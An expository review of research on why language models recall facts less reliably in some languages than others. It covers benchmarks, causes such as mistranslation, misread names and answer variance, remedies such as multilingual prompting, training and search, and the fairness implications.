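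When a model answers a question correctly in the source language, the benchmark's *transfer score* measures how often it also answers correctly in other languages. GPT-4o scored 67.0% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 65.0%, so both failed in other languages on about a third of the facts they had recalled in the source language. Four smaller open models scored between 17% and 40%. Scores were similar on a second set of questions, drawn from each edition's most viewed articles, so obscure topics don't seem to explain the failures.

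Whether the two languages shared an alphabet mattered a great deal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's scores ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked in Indonesian, which is unrelated to German but uses the same alphabet. Both pairs had fewer than 30 questions. The model averaged 78.6% on facts from Hindi articles when asked in the other languages, but only 59.6% on facts from the other languages when asked in Hindi. It therefore seems to have more trouble with questions in Hindi than with facts it learned from Hindi text.

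### Badly translated questions

Some wrong answers are caused by grammatical errors in the question. Multilingual LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, was made by translating templates such as "[X] was born in [Y]" separately from the names and then joining them. In Russian, the verb must match the person's gender, but the template's verb is masculine, so the sentence about the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, a woman, is ungrammatical.

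In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) instead used Google Translate on each complete sentence. They gave Llama-2-7B both versions and recorded how often it ranked the correct answer above as many as 50 wrong ones.

| Language | Template | Whole sentence | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% | +7.4 |
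| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% | +9.1 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% | +3.7 |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% | −0.3 |

Semenov and Sennrich describe the gain as up to 10%. The model had learned nothing new, so the original scores must have understated what it could recall. Better grammar may not explain the whole gain, though, because Google's versions of the names may also have helped. When ChatGPT translated the full sentences but had to use the dataset's own versions of the names, scores rose by only 3.3 points in Russian and 3.6 in Czech, and fell by 5.4 in Croatian.

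Clumsy grammar lowers a language's scores no matter which country the question is about, so it exaggerates English's advantage but mostly cancels out of the associative gap.

A mistranslated name can cause a model to answer a question wrongly. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) found an ECLeKTic question about the Rock Basement festival, which the Chinese version called "Rock Cellar". Restoring the original name confirmed that the mistranslation had caused the wrong answers.

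### Misreading a name

Even when a question is translated correctly, a model may not recognise what it is about. When Aggarwal and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B in English which country Dijon is in, it answered France and added that the city is the capital of the Côte-d'Or department. When asked in Hindi, it read the name as "De Janeiro", answered Brazil, which is the correct country for Rio de Janeiro, and went on to describe that city.

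One example can't show how common this is, but larger tests also suggest that names are part of the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They were 13% less accurate when the question was in a different script from the fact's source language. Starting the model's English reasoning with the name in its original language helped most on these questions.

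Piratla and colleagues ran a similar test on ECLeKTic with Gemini 2.0 models. They kept each question translated but put the names back into the source language, so a Hebrew question based on a Hindi article would contain the key name in Hindi. This recovered 60–70% of the drop in accuracy, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

However, a name in Hindi also indicates which language the fact comes from, and that clue can help by itself. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash the source language, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 70.0%. Adding the article's title in that language raised it to 75.8%. More than half of the improvement came from the language clue alone, so misread names may cause less of the drop than the 60–70% suggests.

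Models can also recognise names in scripts where they have probably never seen them. One ECLeKTic question asks which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh. Piratla and colleagues found the name Pavagadh online only in Hindi, English and Korean, but models answered correctly in almost every language. Across the benchmark, the number of languages in which a name appears online was a poor predictor of how many languages models answered correctly in.

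### Understanding the text

A model might recognise the name but misunderstand the rest of the question. Researchers can separate understanding from recall by putting the relevant text in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember it. When Goldman and colleagues added the Wikipedia passage in its source language and asked the question in another, Gemini 2.0 Flash's transfer score rose from 62.3% to 96.0%. This suggests that the model could nearly always understand the question and write the answer in these 12 languages, and that its errors without the passage were mostly failures of recall.

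The loss was larger, at 0.078 or about 17% of the English score, when da Silva and Eicher had models answer English questions about articles in other languages. Their 18 languages include Fon, Aymara and Amharic, which have far less text online than any language in ECLeKTic. The gap was slightly larger for articles published after a model's training data ended, so memory of the articles is unlikely to explain it.

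Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Another model wrote the main questions and reference answers from the English articles. A model that reads the English article can repeat the same words, while one that reads it in Portuguese has to translate and may choose a synonym. This would explain why even Portuguese, which has plenty of training text, had a gap of 0.061, and why the gap was largest on questions about details stated directly in the article.

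Part of the loss is still real. Human judges compared pairs of English answers to the same question without knowing which language the model had read. When they chose one, they preferred the answer based on text in the language with more resources 61.6% of the time. The true loss is probably smaller than 17%, but it shows that models can misunderstand text even when they don't have to recall anything.

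### Retrieving the fact and naming it in the right language

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and in open models researchers can look through these layers for the point where an answer goes wrong. A technique called the *logit lens* shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer.

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, traced how answers form across the layers of Llama-2-7B and the much smaller BLOOM-560M. When they asked Llama-2-7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers favoured the English word "Ottawa", but it finally answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. In Spanish, it likewise switched from Amsterdam to The Hague. Across many questions answered wrongly, the correct answer on average rose towards the top of the ranking in the middle layers, and the wrong one overtook it only near the end.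 Wang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the switch from a representation shared between languages to the language of the question.

To test whether the last layers cause errors, researchers replaced them with a linear formula fitted to questions that the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. The last layers therefore cause some errors, but the formula removed only about 16% of Llama-2-7B's errors and 15% of BLOOM's, so there may be other causes too.

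Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that Llama-3.2-3B sometimes failed to retrieve the answer and sometimes failed to translate it. They asked the model about 477 facts, such as the main religion of Thailand, in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Only 21.3% of its answers were right. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the model did not translate it into the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never ranked first.

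The two groups counted different errors, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues looked at facts that the model got right in English, while Lu and colleagues counted every wrong answer, so some of the 78.3% may be facts that Llama-3.2-3B could not recall in any language. But Wang and colleagues' curves are averages, which can hide many individual questions where retrieval failed.

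Lu and colleagues also found more direct evidence that the language itself interferes with retrieval. Before finding an answer, the model must identify what kind of fact the question asks for, such as a religion. The word for that kind of fact reached the top of the rankings in 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages.

They then changed the model's internal activity as it answered. To help it convert English answers into the language of the question, they measured how its activity differed, on average, between translating a word and recalling a fact, and added that difference at layer 21. The share of correct English answers that it converted successfully rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. Adding a second signal at layer 3, taken from runs in which the prompt included five solved examples, improved retrieval. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by an average of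 19 points. Neither change supplied the missing answers, so the model must have held many facts that it was failing to produce.

These results come from one small model and mostly well-known facts. The scoring may also be a little generous, because it looks for the answer in the next token. This can miss errors like one reported by Wang and colleagues, in which BLOOM was asked in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif is on and answered "South America" instead of "Antarctica". The Chinese names of the two continents begin with the same token.

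A model can also give the right answer in the wrong language. *PolyFact* (2026) reports that this happens especially with proper nouns, because English names are common in training text. The 13-language benchmark counts such answers as correct, but other benchmarks may not. In NaijaFacts, requesting answers in English made little difference, so writing the answer in the question's language was probably not the main difficulty.

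### Right on some tries and wrong on others

The failures described so far could all make a model give the same wrong answer every time, but Piratla and colleagues argue that most errors are less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash can give 1992 as the founding year of the organisation Kreeda Bharti when asked in Hindi, but it often gets the year wrong when asked in Hebrew.

They call an error *biased* if the model's most likely answer in the target language differs from its most likely answer in the source language. An error is *unbiased* if the most likely answer is the same in both, but the model gives other answers more often in the target language. In their account, the model has a score *s* for each possible answer, and the probability of answer *i* is:

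P(*i*) = e^(α*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(α*s*ⱼ)

The number α sets how strongly the model favours high-scoring answers. Suppose the scores are 3 for 1992 and 1 each for 1986 and 1990. If α is 1 in Hindi and 0.5 in Hebrew, the model answers 1992 about 79% of the time in Hindi and 58% in Hebrew. The model is wrong twice as often in Hebrew, but 1992 is still its most likely answer. If the error were biased, another year would have the highest score.

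Researchers can distinguish unbiased errors from biased ones by asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer. This majority vote corrects unbiased errors but reinforces biased ones. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over 11 tries is right about 75% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the vote is right only 25% of the time.

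Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from each of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The more answers they combined, the closer the results in the source and target languages became. With all ten, they estimate that the two languages agreed on about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and about 95% of questions in a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with answer options in mixed languages. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) also found that answers vary significantly more between runs in languages with fewer resources.

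Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for voting. At temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash always dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986. At the default temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7, close to the correct year of 1992, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. A model may therefore have a fact even if it answers wrongly at temperature 0, the setting used for the 13-language benchmark. But the average isn't proof that Gemini has this fact, since guesses for any organisation of that era might centre on the same years.

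### What the 90% counts

The 90% is calculated over all ECLeKTic questions, including those that a model answered the same way in both languages from the start, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap voting removes. The table shows the gap when each model answered once. The last two columns come from subtracting the share of questions that the model got right in both languages.

| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop (points) | Right only in source | Right only in target |
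| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 10.9 | 19.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 8.8 | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 3.8 | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 6.0 | 13.7% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 13.4 | 20.6% | 7.2% |

Biased errors could cause most of the gap even if the languages agree on 90% of questions after voting. If a model is right in the source language and wrong in the target language on all of the other 10%, those questions could account for the whole drop in three of the models and most of it in the other two.

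The last column is better evidence for Piratla and colleagues' view. Every model answered 7–9% of questions correctly only in the target language. That would be surprising if the facts were missing in that language, but random variation produces differences in both directions.

The way they measured agreement also makes the 90% hard to interpret. They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the average for the source language with the average for all 11 other languages. That second average could hide a consistent error in Hebrew alone. The answers can also agree but be wrong. On the multiple-choice test, a disagreement counts only in part. If a model chooses option A six times out of ten in the original version and four times out of ten in the mixed one, where it chooses B most often, this counts as 0.2 of a disagreement.

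A cleaner check used exact matching on the questions whose answer is a year. After voting, the difference in accuracy was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models tested. But these questions make up only about 18% of ECLeKTic, or roughly 70 questions, so a real difference of several points could easily go undetected.

Piratla and colleagues also found that a model's answers agree across languages more often when it is confident in the source language. Their account predicts this, but another possible explanation is that models are probably most confident about well-documented facts, which are more likely to appear in other languages too. High confidence in the source language does not guarantee high confidence in the target language. By their formula, if a question has 100 possible answers and α is half as large in the target language, confidence could fall from 99%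 in the source language to 50% in the target language.

Bajpai and colleagues found that when a model always recalled a fact in the source language, it answered correctly in other languages about 82% of the time. This result fits both accounts. The model might get each fact wrong on 18% of tries, in which case a majority vote over repeated answers would fix most of the errors. But voting wouldn't help if the model gets the same 18% of facts wrong every time. A more direct test would select questions that a model reliably gets right in the source language but often gets wrong in another, and count how many it gets right in the second language after a vote.

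The benefit of restoring names doesn't show how an unfamiliar spelling causes errors. The spelling could make a model misread the name every time, as may have happened with Dijon, or only lower its confidence in an answer it would otherwise give. The 60–70% and the 90% therefore refer to overlapping sets of errors and can't be added together.

The 90% also seems hard to reconcile with the training experiments, in which small models shared almost no invented facts between languages. If a model has learned a fact only in Arabic and can't use it in English, its English answers are guesses, and voting on guesses doesn't help. Oji and colleagues, who deleted every Persian sentence about the subjects they tested, found slightly more transfer than those experiments did. In Persian, their model correctly answered 39.9% of the questions about facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those about facts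 it didn't. Allowing for lucky guesses, only about a fifth of the known facts transferred to Persian.

Both results can be right, because the 90% figure comes from models that are far larger, can reason before answering, and may have been trained on the ECLeKTic facts in more than one language. Piratla and colleagues limit their conclusions to languages with enough training text. I think random variation causes part of the gap in leading models, probably a large part, but their 90% figure doesn't measure how large.

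### Absent, unreachable and unsteady facts

A wrong answer can mean that the model doesn't know the fact, that it knows the fact but can't recall it when asked in that language, or that it recalls the fact only some of the time. These problems need different remedies, and researchers can't distinguish them from a single answer. They would first need to check that the question was translated properly and that a correct answer wasn't marked wrong only because of its language. They could then ask the question about ten times in each language, and again with a hint, such as the name in its original spelling.

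Instructing the model to reason in the source language could also help. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) gives an example in which a model invents an answer when it reasons in English but finds the correct one when it reasons in Japanese, which shows that the model had the fact but could not reach it in English.

The same fact can be unsteady in French and unreachable in Hebrew, so each language needs its own test. If a model recalls a fact in the source language but not in another language, whatever help it gets, the fact counts as unreachable in that other language.

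| State of the fact | Repeated answers in the source language | Repeated answers in the question language | Observation that identifies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent | Wrong or scattered | Wrong or scattered | Neither voting nor help produces the right answer in any language |
| Unreachable | Mostly right | Mostly wrong, and the right answer is not the most common | Voting fails, but the model answers correctly in the source language and often does so elsewhere with help |
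| Unsteady | Mostly right | Mixed, with the right answer the most common | Voting produces the right answer without any help |

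## Methods that reduce the gap

When a model recalls a fact inconsistently, repeating the question can correct the error. When it has learned a fact but can't recall it in the language of the question, asking in another language can help. When it hasn't learned the fact, it needs more training or a document that contains the fact. Some of these methods raise accuracy in every language, so a higher score doesn't always mean a smaller gap between languages.

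### Translating the question

The simplest remedy is to have the model translate the question into English and then answer in the original language. This adds little text, and it can help if the model misreads the question or recalls the fact better in English. Piratla and colleagues compared this method with adding one, three or five translations into other languages to the original question. The model then gives one answer based on all the versions.

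Both methods were tested on ECLeKTic. An answer counts in the table only if the model also answered correctly in the question's source language.

| Model | Question only | English first | One translation | Three translations | Five translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.8% | 44.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3% | 54.7% | 51.9% | 50.5% | 55.6% |
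| GPT-5 mini | 29.0% | 27.9% | 31.7% | 33.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 50.1% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7% | 36.2% | 30.8% | 35.8% | 35.7% |

Translating into English helped three of the five models and slightly hurt the two from OpenAI. Using five translations helped every model, by 3.5 to 12 points, though GPT-5 got almost all of its gain from the first translation. DeepSeek-R1 gained as much from English alone as from five translations, so its main difficulty was probably working in languages other than English.

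Piratla and colleagues take these gains as further evidence that errors come from random variation, which several wordings of a question would average out. But the translations also spell each name in several scripts, and a model that misreads a name in Hindi may recognise it in Korean. The researchers never added a translation in the script of the source language, so the translations did not reveal the original spelling. Translating into English can restore that spelling, because seven of ECLeKTic's 12 languages use the Latin alphabet.

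The translations added to the prompt came with the dataset. A chatbot would have to write its own, and its mistakes would end up in the prompt.

### Thinking in the fact's language

A prompt can also specify the language the model should think in. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, translated 3,871 multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests into English. They added instructions such as "Think in Chinese and answer in English" and tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B.

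When the question was in English and the instruction named the test's original language, accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and test, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. When the question was in the original language and the instruction was to think in English, accuracy fell in all 12, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. The changes are small, but their direction is too consistent to be chance.

Telling a model to think in a question's original language takes almost no effort, but it recovers little of the accuracy lost when the question is translated. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 78.1% on the Korean questions when they were asked in Korean and 67.6% when they were asked in English. Telling it to think in Korean raised the English score to 69.3%, closing about a sixth of the gap.

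One reason may be that a model told to think in Korean doesn't necessarily do so. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from Gemini on the Chinese test, where it usually wrote its reasoning in Chinese despite the instruction to answer in English. Writing the reasoning in the fact's language may therefore matter more than the instruction to think in that language.

### Trying several languages

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) tested this more directly by having models translate the question into another language, answer it in that language and translate the answer back. The study covered six models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, and 17 languages. It used ECLeKTic and CLIKE, a set of general facts about subjects that have Wikipedia articles in all the languages tested.

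| Strategy | Attempts | ECLeKTic | CLIKE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 1 | 38.4% | 54.6% |
| Reason in the question's language | 1 | 44.6% | 62.1% |
| Reason in the question's language | 13 | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| Go through English | 1 | 47.6% | 66.2% |
| Go through the fact's source language | 1 | 51.0% | |
| Choose a language after considering the fact's origin | 1 | 53.1% | 70.4% |
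| Choose a language after considering the fact's origin | 13 | 59.3% | 75.0% |

The most accurate single-attempt method was to ask the model which language was most likely to have information about the subject, then have it answer in that language. For example, the model was asked in Italian where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied law. When it worked through English, it gave the plausible but wrong answer of the University of Buenos Aires. When it could choose the language, it inferred from his name that Spanish was best and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

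On ECLeKTic, reasoning added about 6 points over a direct answer, and choosing the language added another 8.5. The model scored 2 points higher when it chose the language itself than when it was told the true source language. This is probably because thinking about a subject's origin brings up useful details, and the model skipped that step when it was told the language.

Accuracy on ECLeKTic's English questions also rose, from 44.5% to 56.2%, when the model chose the language. Translating every question into English left their accuracy unchanged, because they were already in English.

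On CLIKE, asking the question 13 times in the same language and taking a majority vote scored 61.2%, compared with 62.1% for a single attempt. Voting should have helped if most errors were random. Another way of combining the 13 answers reached only 64.0%, well below the 70.4% from one attempt in a chosen language. Many of these facts therefore seem to have been inaccessible in the question's language, rather than recalled only some of the time. On ECLeKTic, repetition raised the score by 6 points, but the researchers used a selection rule that could favour an answer given by only a few attempts.

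When the model attempted each ECLeKTic question 13 times in chosen languages, at least one answer was right for 81.7% of the questions, but the method selected the right answer for only 59.3%. Part of that difference is luck, because 13 guesses are more likely than one to include a correct answer, but choosing between conflicting answers is now a large part of the problem. Having the model work through several languages within a single reply cannot replace separate attempts, because in 99% of such replies the answer stayed the same after the first change of language.

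The method also narrowed the accuracy gap between languages. On CLIKE, direct answers were right 66.5% of the time in English and 37.3% in Chinese. With 13 attempts in chosen languages, accuracy rose to 77.7% and 66.6%. However, the researchers switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in reasoning, and models that reason before every answer may already get some of this benefit.

### Training a model to reason in the question's language

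Developers can train a model to recall facts better in every language instead of changing the prompt. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* tried this by training Qwen-2.5-7B on 85% of the questions in GeoFact-X, its five-country benchmark, and testing it on the rest. No test question repeated a training question, even in another language, so the model could not improve by memorising the answers.

Their method, M2A, uses a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. Google Translate puts each training question into other languages, and the model writes several answers to it. A program scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score has three parts:

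- one for resembling a reference explanation as a whole
- one for matching it step by step
- one for staying in the question's language

Both comparisons with the reference use a model that converts text in any language into a list of numbers. For the explanation as a whole, the reward is:

reward = max(cos(*o*, *y*) − cos(*o*′, *y*′) + 1, 0)

Here *o* is the model's output, *y* is the reference explanation, and cos measures the similarity between the vectors that represent them. *o*′ and *y*′ are the same texts with their parts shuffled. Subtracting the shuffled texts' similarity stops the model from earning a high reward just by using the same words, or the same language, as the reference.

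| Training | Associative accuracy | Non-associative accuracy | Gap (points) | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.7% | 24.3% | 9.4 | 26.2% |
| Imitating reference explanations | 37.1% | 27.3% | 9.8 | 29.3% |
| Plain GRPO | 37.6% | 30.7% | 6.9 | 32.1% |
| M2A | 41.3% | 29.7% | 11.6 | 32.0% |

M2A made the model more accurate but widened the associative gap. Both kinds of accuracy rose by about 22% of their original value, so the higher one gained more points. Plain GRPO, without the three special rewards, reached the same overall accuracy and narrowed the gap to 6.9 points. M2A produced better explanations in the question's language, which was its main purpose and helps people check answers. But rewarding a model for reasoning in the question's language may discourage it from using another language in which it recalls the fact better.

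Training on translations into Thai alone worked about as well as using all the languages (32.2% overall accuracy), so the method doesn't need data in every language. Translating the model's finished answers into the question's language did not help (31.8% overall), because translation cannot supply a fact the model failed to recall.

Kang and Kim tried a cheaper kind of training, in which they continued training Llama 3.1 70B on 100,000 Korean statements about Korean culture, none directly related to the test questions. Training on the statements alone barely changed accuracy on the English versions of the Korean questions (62.8% before and 62.9% after). Adding "Let's think in Korean" to the statements raised it to 64.5%, about the same as training on English translations (64.6%). The translations lowered accuracy in Korean by 1.3 points, while the added phrase did not. With only 1,345 questions,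 differences this small could be due to chance.

### Giving two languages the same words

Word-wise translation acts earlier, before facts become tied to a language. Having found that separate tokens alone can stop two languages from sharing facts, Gaber and colleagues rewrote the Arabic training text in English words:

1. A dictionary replaces each Arabic word with one English word, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. One sentence becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge".
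2. A fixed spelling system converts any word missing from the dictionary into Latin letters. The dictionary covers 99.7% of the words in running text.
3. The model trains on the rewritten Arabic together with ordinary English.
4. When someone uses the model, a program rewrites their Arabic in the same way and turns the model's output back into Arabic script.

For English and Arabic, the equivalence score rose from 0.9% to 12.6% in the smaller model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model. For English and Russian, it rose from 1.9% to 23.3%.

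The improvement came from shared meanings, not shared letters. Shuffling the dictionary, so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English one, gave a score of only 3.0%. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters without translating it gave −0.3%. Two methods that left the Arabic script in place also did little. Randomly swapping words for their translations in some documents gave 2.2%, and training the model to process matching passages in similar ways gave 2.5%.

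A score of 12.6% is still low, and the equivalence score tends to overstate transfer. On a logarithmic learning curve, 12.6% would mean that an exposure in the other language is worth less than a hundredth of one in the same language. Transfer was also higher from Arabic into English (17.9%) than from English into Arabic (7.3%), although speakers of languages with less text would benefit most from transfer into their own languages.

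Rewritten Arabic takes about 30% more tokens, which makes every answer more expensive. The model also cannot distinguish rewritten Arabic from English, so someone must set the output language in advance. Letting matching words share 90% of their internal representation, rather than all of it, solves that problem but lowers the score to 9.6%. Developers have to train a model this way from the start, so they cannot apply the method to an existing chatbot. Gaber and colleagues tested it only on pairs of languages, and a single set of English words may not work equally well for dozens of languages.

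### Searching for the fact

Without more training, search is the only method here that can supply a fact the model never learned. A typical system converts the question and each document into lists of numbers, ranks the documents by how similar their numbers are to the question's, and puts the top few into the prompt. The model can then take the answer from those documents instead of relying on its training. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered ECLeKTic questions almost perfectly when Goldman and colleagues gave it the right passage, even when the passage and the question were in different languages.

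Finding that passage is the hard part. In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) wrote documents about an invented festival and an invented war, so that no model could already know the answers. They translated the documents into English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic and tested eight systems for ranking them. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the question's language, compared with about 20% expected from a system that ignored language.

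They also tested how models use the documents they are given. Each prompt contained two documents in different languages, often including one in the question's language. Answers drew on the document in the question's language 42% of the time, drew on the foreign one 30% of the time, and combined the two only 9% of the time.

The preference depended on what the documents contained. When they contradicted each other, models followed the one in the question's language 35% of the time and the one in a foreign language 12% of the time. When only one document contained the answer, the figures were almost equal, at 41% and 40%. So models could use a foreign document when no other had the answer. For a little-known local fact, the larger risk is that the ranking leaves out the document that has it. For example, a Hindi question about a German voice actor could bring up ten loosely related Hindi pages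 and miss the one German page with the answer.

A search system can reduce this risk by translating the question into the language most likely to have the information and searching in both languages. It can also reserve some of the top search results for documents in other languages, as Sharma and colleagues suggest. Both options require more searches and give the model more text to process. When none of the documents was in the question's language, models tended to favour those in languages with more text, so a Hindi or Arabic source may still have less influence than an English one even when the search covers more languages. All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so current search tools may behave differently.

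### Choosing the most reliable language

*Calibrated multilingualism* is the proposal that a model should estimate which language will give the most reliable answer to each question, and use that language. Aggarwal and colleagues argue for this, calling for models that can assess how reliable their facts are in each language. People could then ask in any language without having to know which language a fact was recorded in.

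Always using the country's own language would be much simpler and would work for many questions, but it doesn't account for how well the model handles that language. On the Arabic test used by Kang and Kim, the better language for the same questions depended on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 83.8% in Arabic and 77.5% in English, while Mistral Small scored 61.6% in Arabic and 66.5% in English. The rule would also do badly on facts documented mainly in English, such as the Nigerian statistics that models recalled best in English.

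Even when the local language is better on average, always using it misses some answers that English would get right. On Hupkes and Bogoychev's local questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered about 34% correctly in the local language, but would have reached 42% with a perfect choice between that language and English for each question. Some of the extra 8 percentage points probably come from lucky answers that the model would not repeat, so the realistic gain is smaller.

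To choose well, a model would need to know several things about itself and the question:

- which languages its training text about the subject was in
- how often it recalls this kind of fact correctly in each of those languages
- whether it can translate the question, and especially the names, without changing them
- how far it can trust its own confidence in each language

Models already have some of the first kind of knowledge, since considering a fact's origin led to the best results in the exploration experiments. But those experiments did not include languages with as little text as Yorùbá or Swahili, and models may recall facts poorly in such a language even when the facts originate in it. A model that chose a language by origin alone would often pick Yorùbá for questions about Nigeria, repeating the fixed rule's mistake.

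Confidence is hard to compare between languages. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its Swahili answers but only 60% of them are right, while in English it is 70% confident and 70% are right. If it picked the more confident answer, it would usually choose the less accurate language. Researchers measure this mismatch with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the difference between accuracy and confidence:

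ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

With one group per language, the error in this example is 30 points in Swahili and zero in English. After correcting for it, the model would treat 90% confidence in Swahili as a 60% chance of being right, and would choose English.

In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) tested two small models on questions asked in the original language, in English, or in both at once. None of the three was best in every case. On a difficult exam in Urdu and Yorùbá, Qwen 3-4B scored 28.6% in the original language, 35.9% in English and 44.6% with both. However, its calibration error rose from 12.8 points in the original language to 17.6 with both, so its confidence was a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct.

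On a reading test in the same two languages, Qwen did better when given only the English version of each question (85.4%) than when given both versions (81.7%), so a second version can interfere with the first. Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing from English on that test and scored 44.3%. This result is hard to explain, because the test uses the same passages in every language and the model scored 81.8% on the English versions of questions in high-resource languages. It may reflect a problem with the set-up rather than a limit of translation.

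Mitra and Agrawal then built a system that starts in the original language and adds English when the model's confidence seems unreliable. They report that it raised accuracy in low-resource languages by 25% to 37.7% and reduced calibration error by 3% to 6%. The system needs access to the model's internal layers, which companies do not normally give chatbot users.

A low calibration error is also not enough to justify choosing a language. A model that guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated but right only a quarter of the time. The choice depends on how likely each answer is to be correct, and calibration only makes the model's estimate of that likelihood reliable.

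A developer could measure accuracy in advance for each combination of language, country and type of fact, and have the system look up the best language for each new question instead of relying on the model's own judgment. This would capture broad patterns, such as higher accuracy in English on questions about Nigerian statistics, but would miss individual facts that the model recalls only in an unexpected language. The developer would also need good test questions in every language, which are hardest to find for low-resource languages, and would have to repeat the measurements whenever the model changed.

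## Who bears the errors and what fairness requires

When one chatbot serves speakers of many languages, some of them get more wrong answers than others. The argument that this is unfair combines four claims:

- People ask questions in their own language.
- Error rates differ between languages.
- Users cannot easily tell which answers are wrong.
- Developers offer the product to everyone on the same terms.

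If all four claims are true, some people pay the same price as others for less reliable answers without knowing it. Each claim is open to objection.

### Users who could switch to English

Many speakers of low-resource languages also read English and could ask their questions in it. This would help with Nigerian statistics, since models got 20% right in English and 11% in Yorùbá. One question used by Afolabi and colleagues asks for the age range of the women interviewed in a 2024 health survey. The answer, 15 to 49, is easy to write in any language. All eight models got it right in English, seven in Nigerian Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá.

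Switching to English helps only people who know it well. People who don't know it well probably have less schooling and fewer ways to check an answer, so the remaining errors would fall on those least able to catch them. Bilingual users also need to know when to switch, because strong models answer some local questions better in the local language. Switching also doesn't help when the model never learned the fact.

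### Smaller gaps in newer models

Another objection is that the gaps are shrinking as models improve, and evidence from school subjects partly supports this. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (Berman, Kansal and Liu, 2025) tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on 54 questions from middle and high school courses, such as what causes ocean tides. For four of the 12 languages, bilingual reviewers counted how many of the key words each answer contained, such as sunlight, carbon dioxide and glucose for photosynthesis. They also scored incorrectness from 1 (nothing false) to 3 (clearly false).

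| Language | Key words, 8B model | Key words, 70B model | Incorrectness, 8B | Incorrectness, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 94.4% | 97.5% | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Farsi | | 87.4% | | 1.06 |
| Hindi | 51.2% | 77.3% | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Hebrew | 27.3% | 69.3% | 1.93 | 1.44 |

The larger model cut the gap between English and Hindi from 43 points to 20. Its Hindi and Farsi answers contained hardly more false statements than its English ones, but they left more out. Topics like tides and photosynthesis aren't specific to any country, so these differences come from the language itself, and a student would meet them in every subject. The exact sizes of the differences are uncertain because different people reviewed each language, and some may have been stricter than others.

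Berman and colleagues conclude that models are less factual in languages with fewer speakers. The number of speakers correlated with the number of key words found (0.46 for the larger model), with a very small *p*-value. But the significance test appears to count every answer separately, although there are only 12 languages to compare. Farsi also scored higher than Hindi, even though it has about a third as many speakers.

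*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) likewise found consistently worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Another language model graded the answers, so the researchers translated some of them between English and Hindi to check whether the grader gave lower scores to answers just for being in Hindi. The language of an answer did not affect its score.

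In the Nigerian languages, the best models of 2026 lost little accuracy on questions about Britain and the United States, while weaker ones lost most of theirs. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which assistant someone uses.

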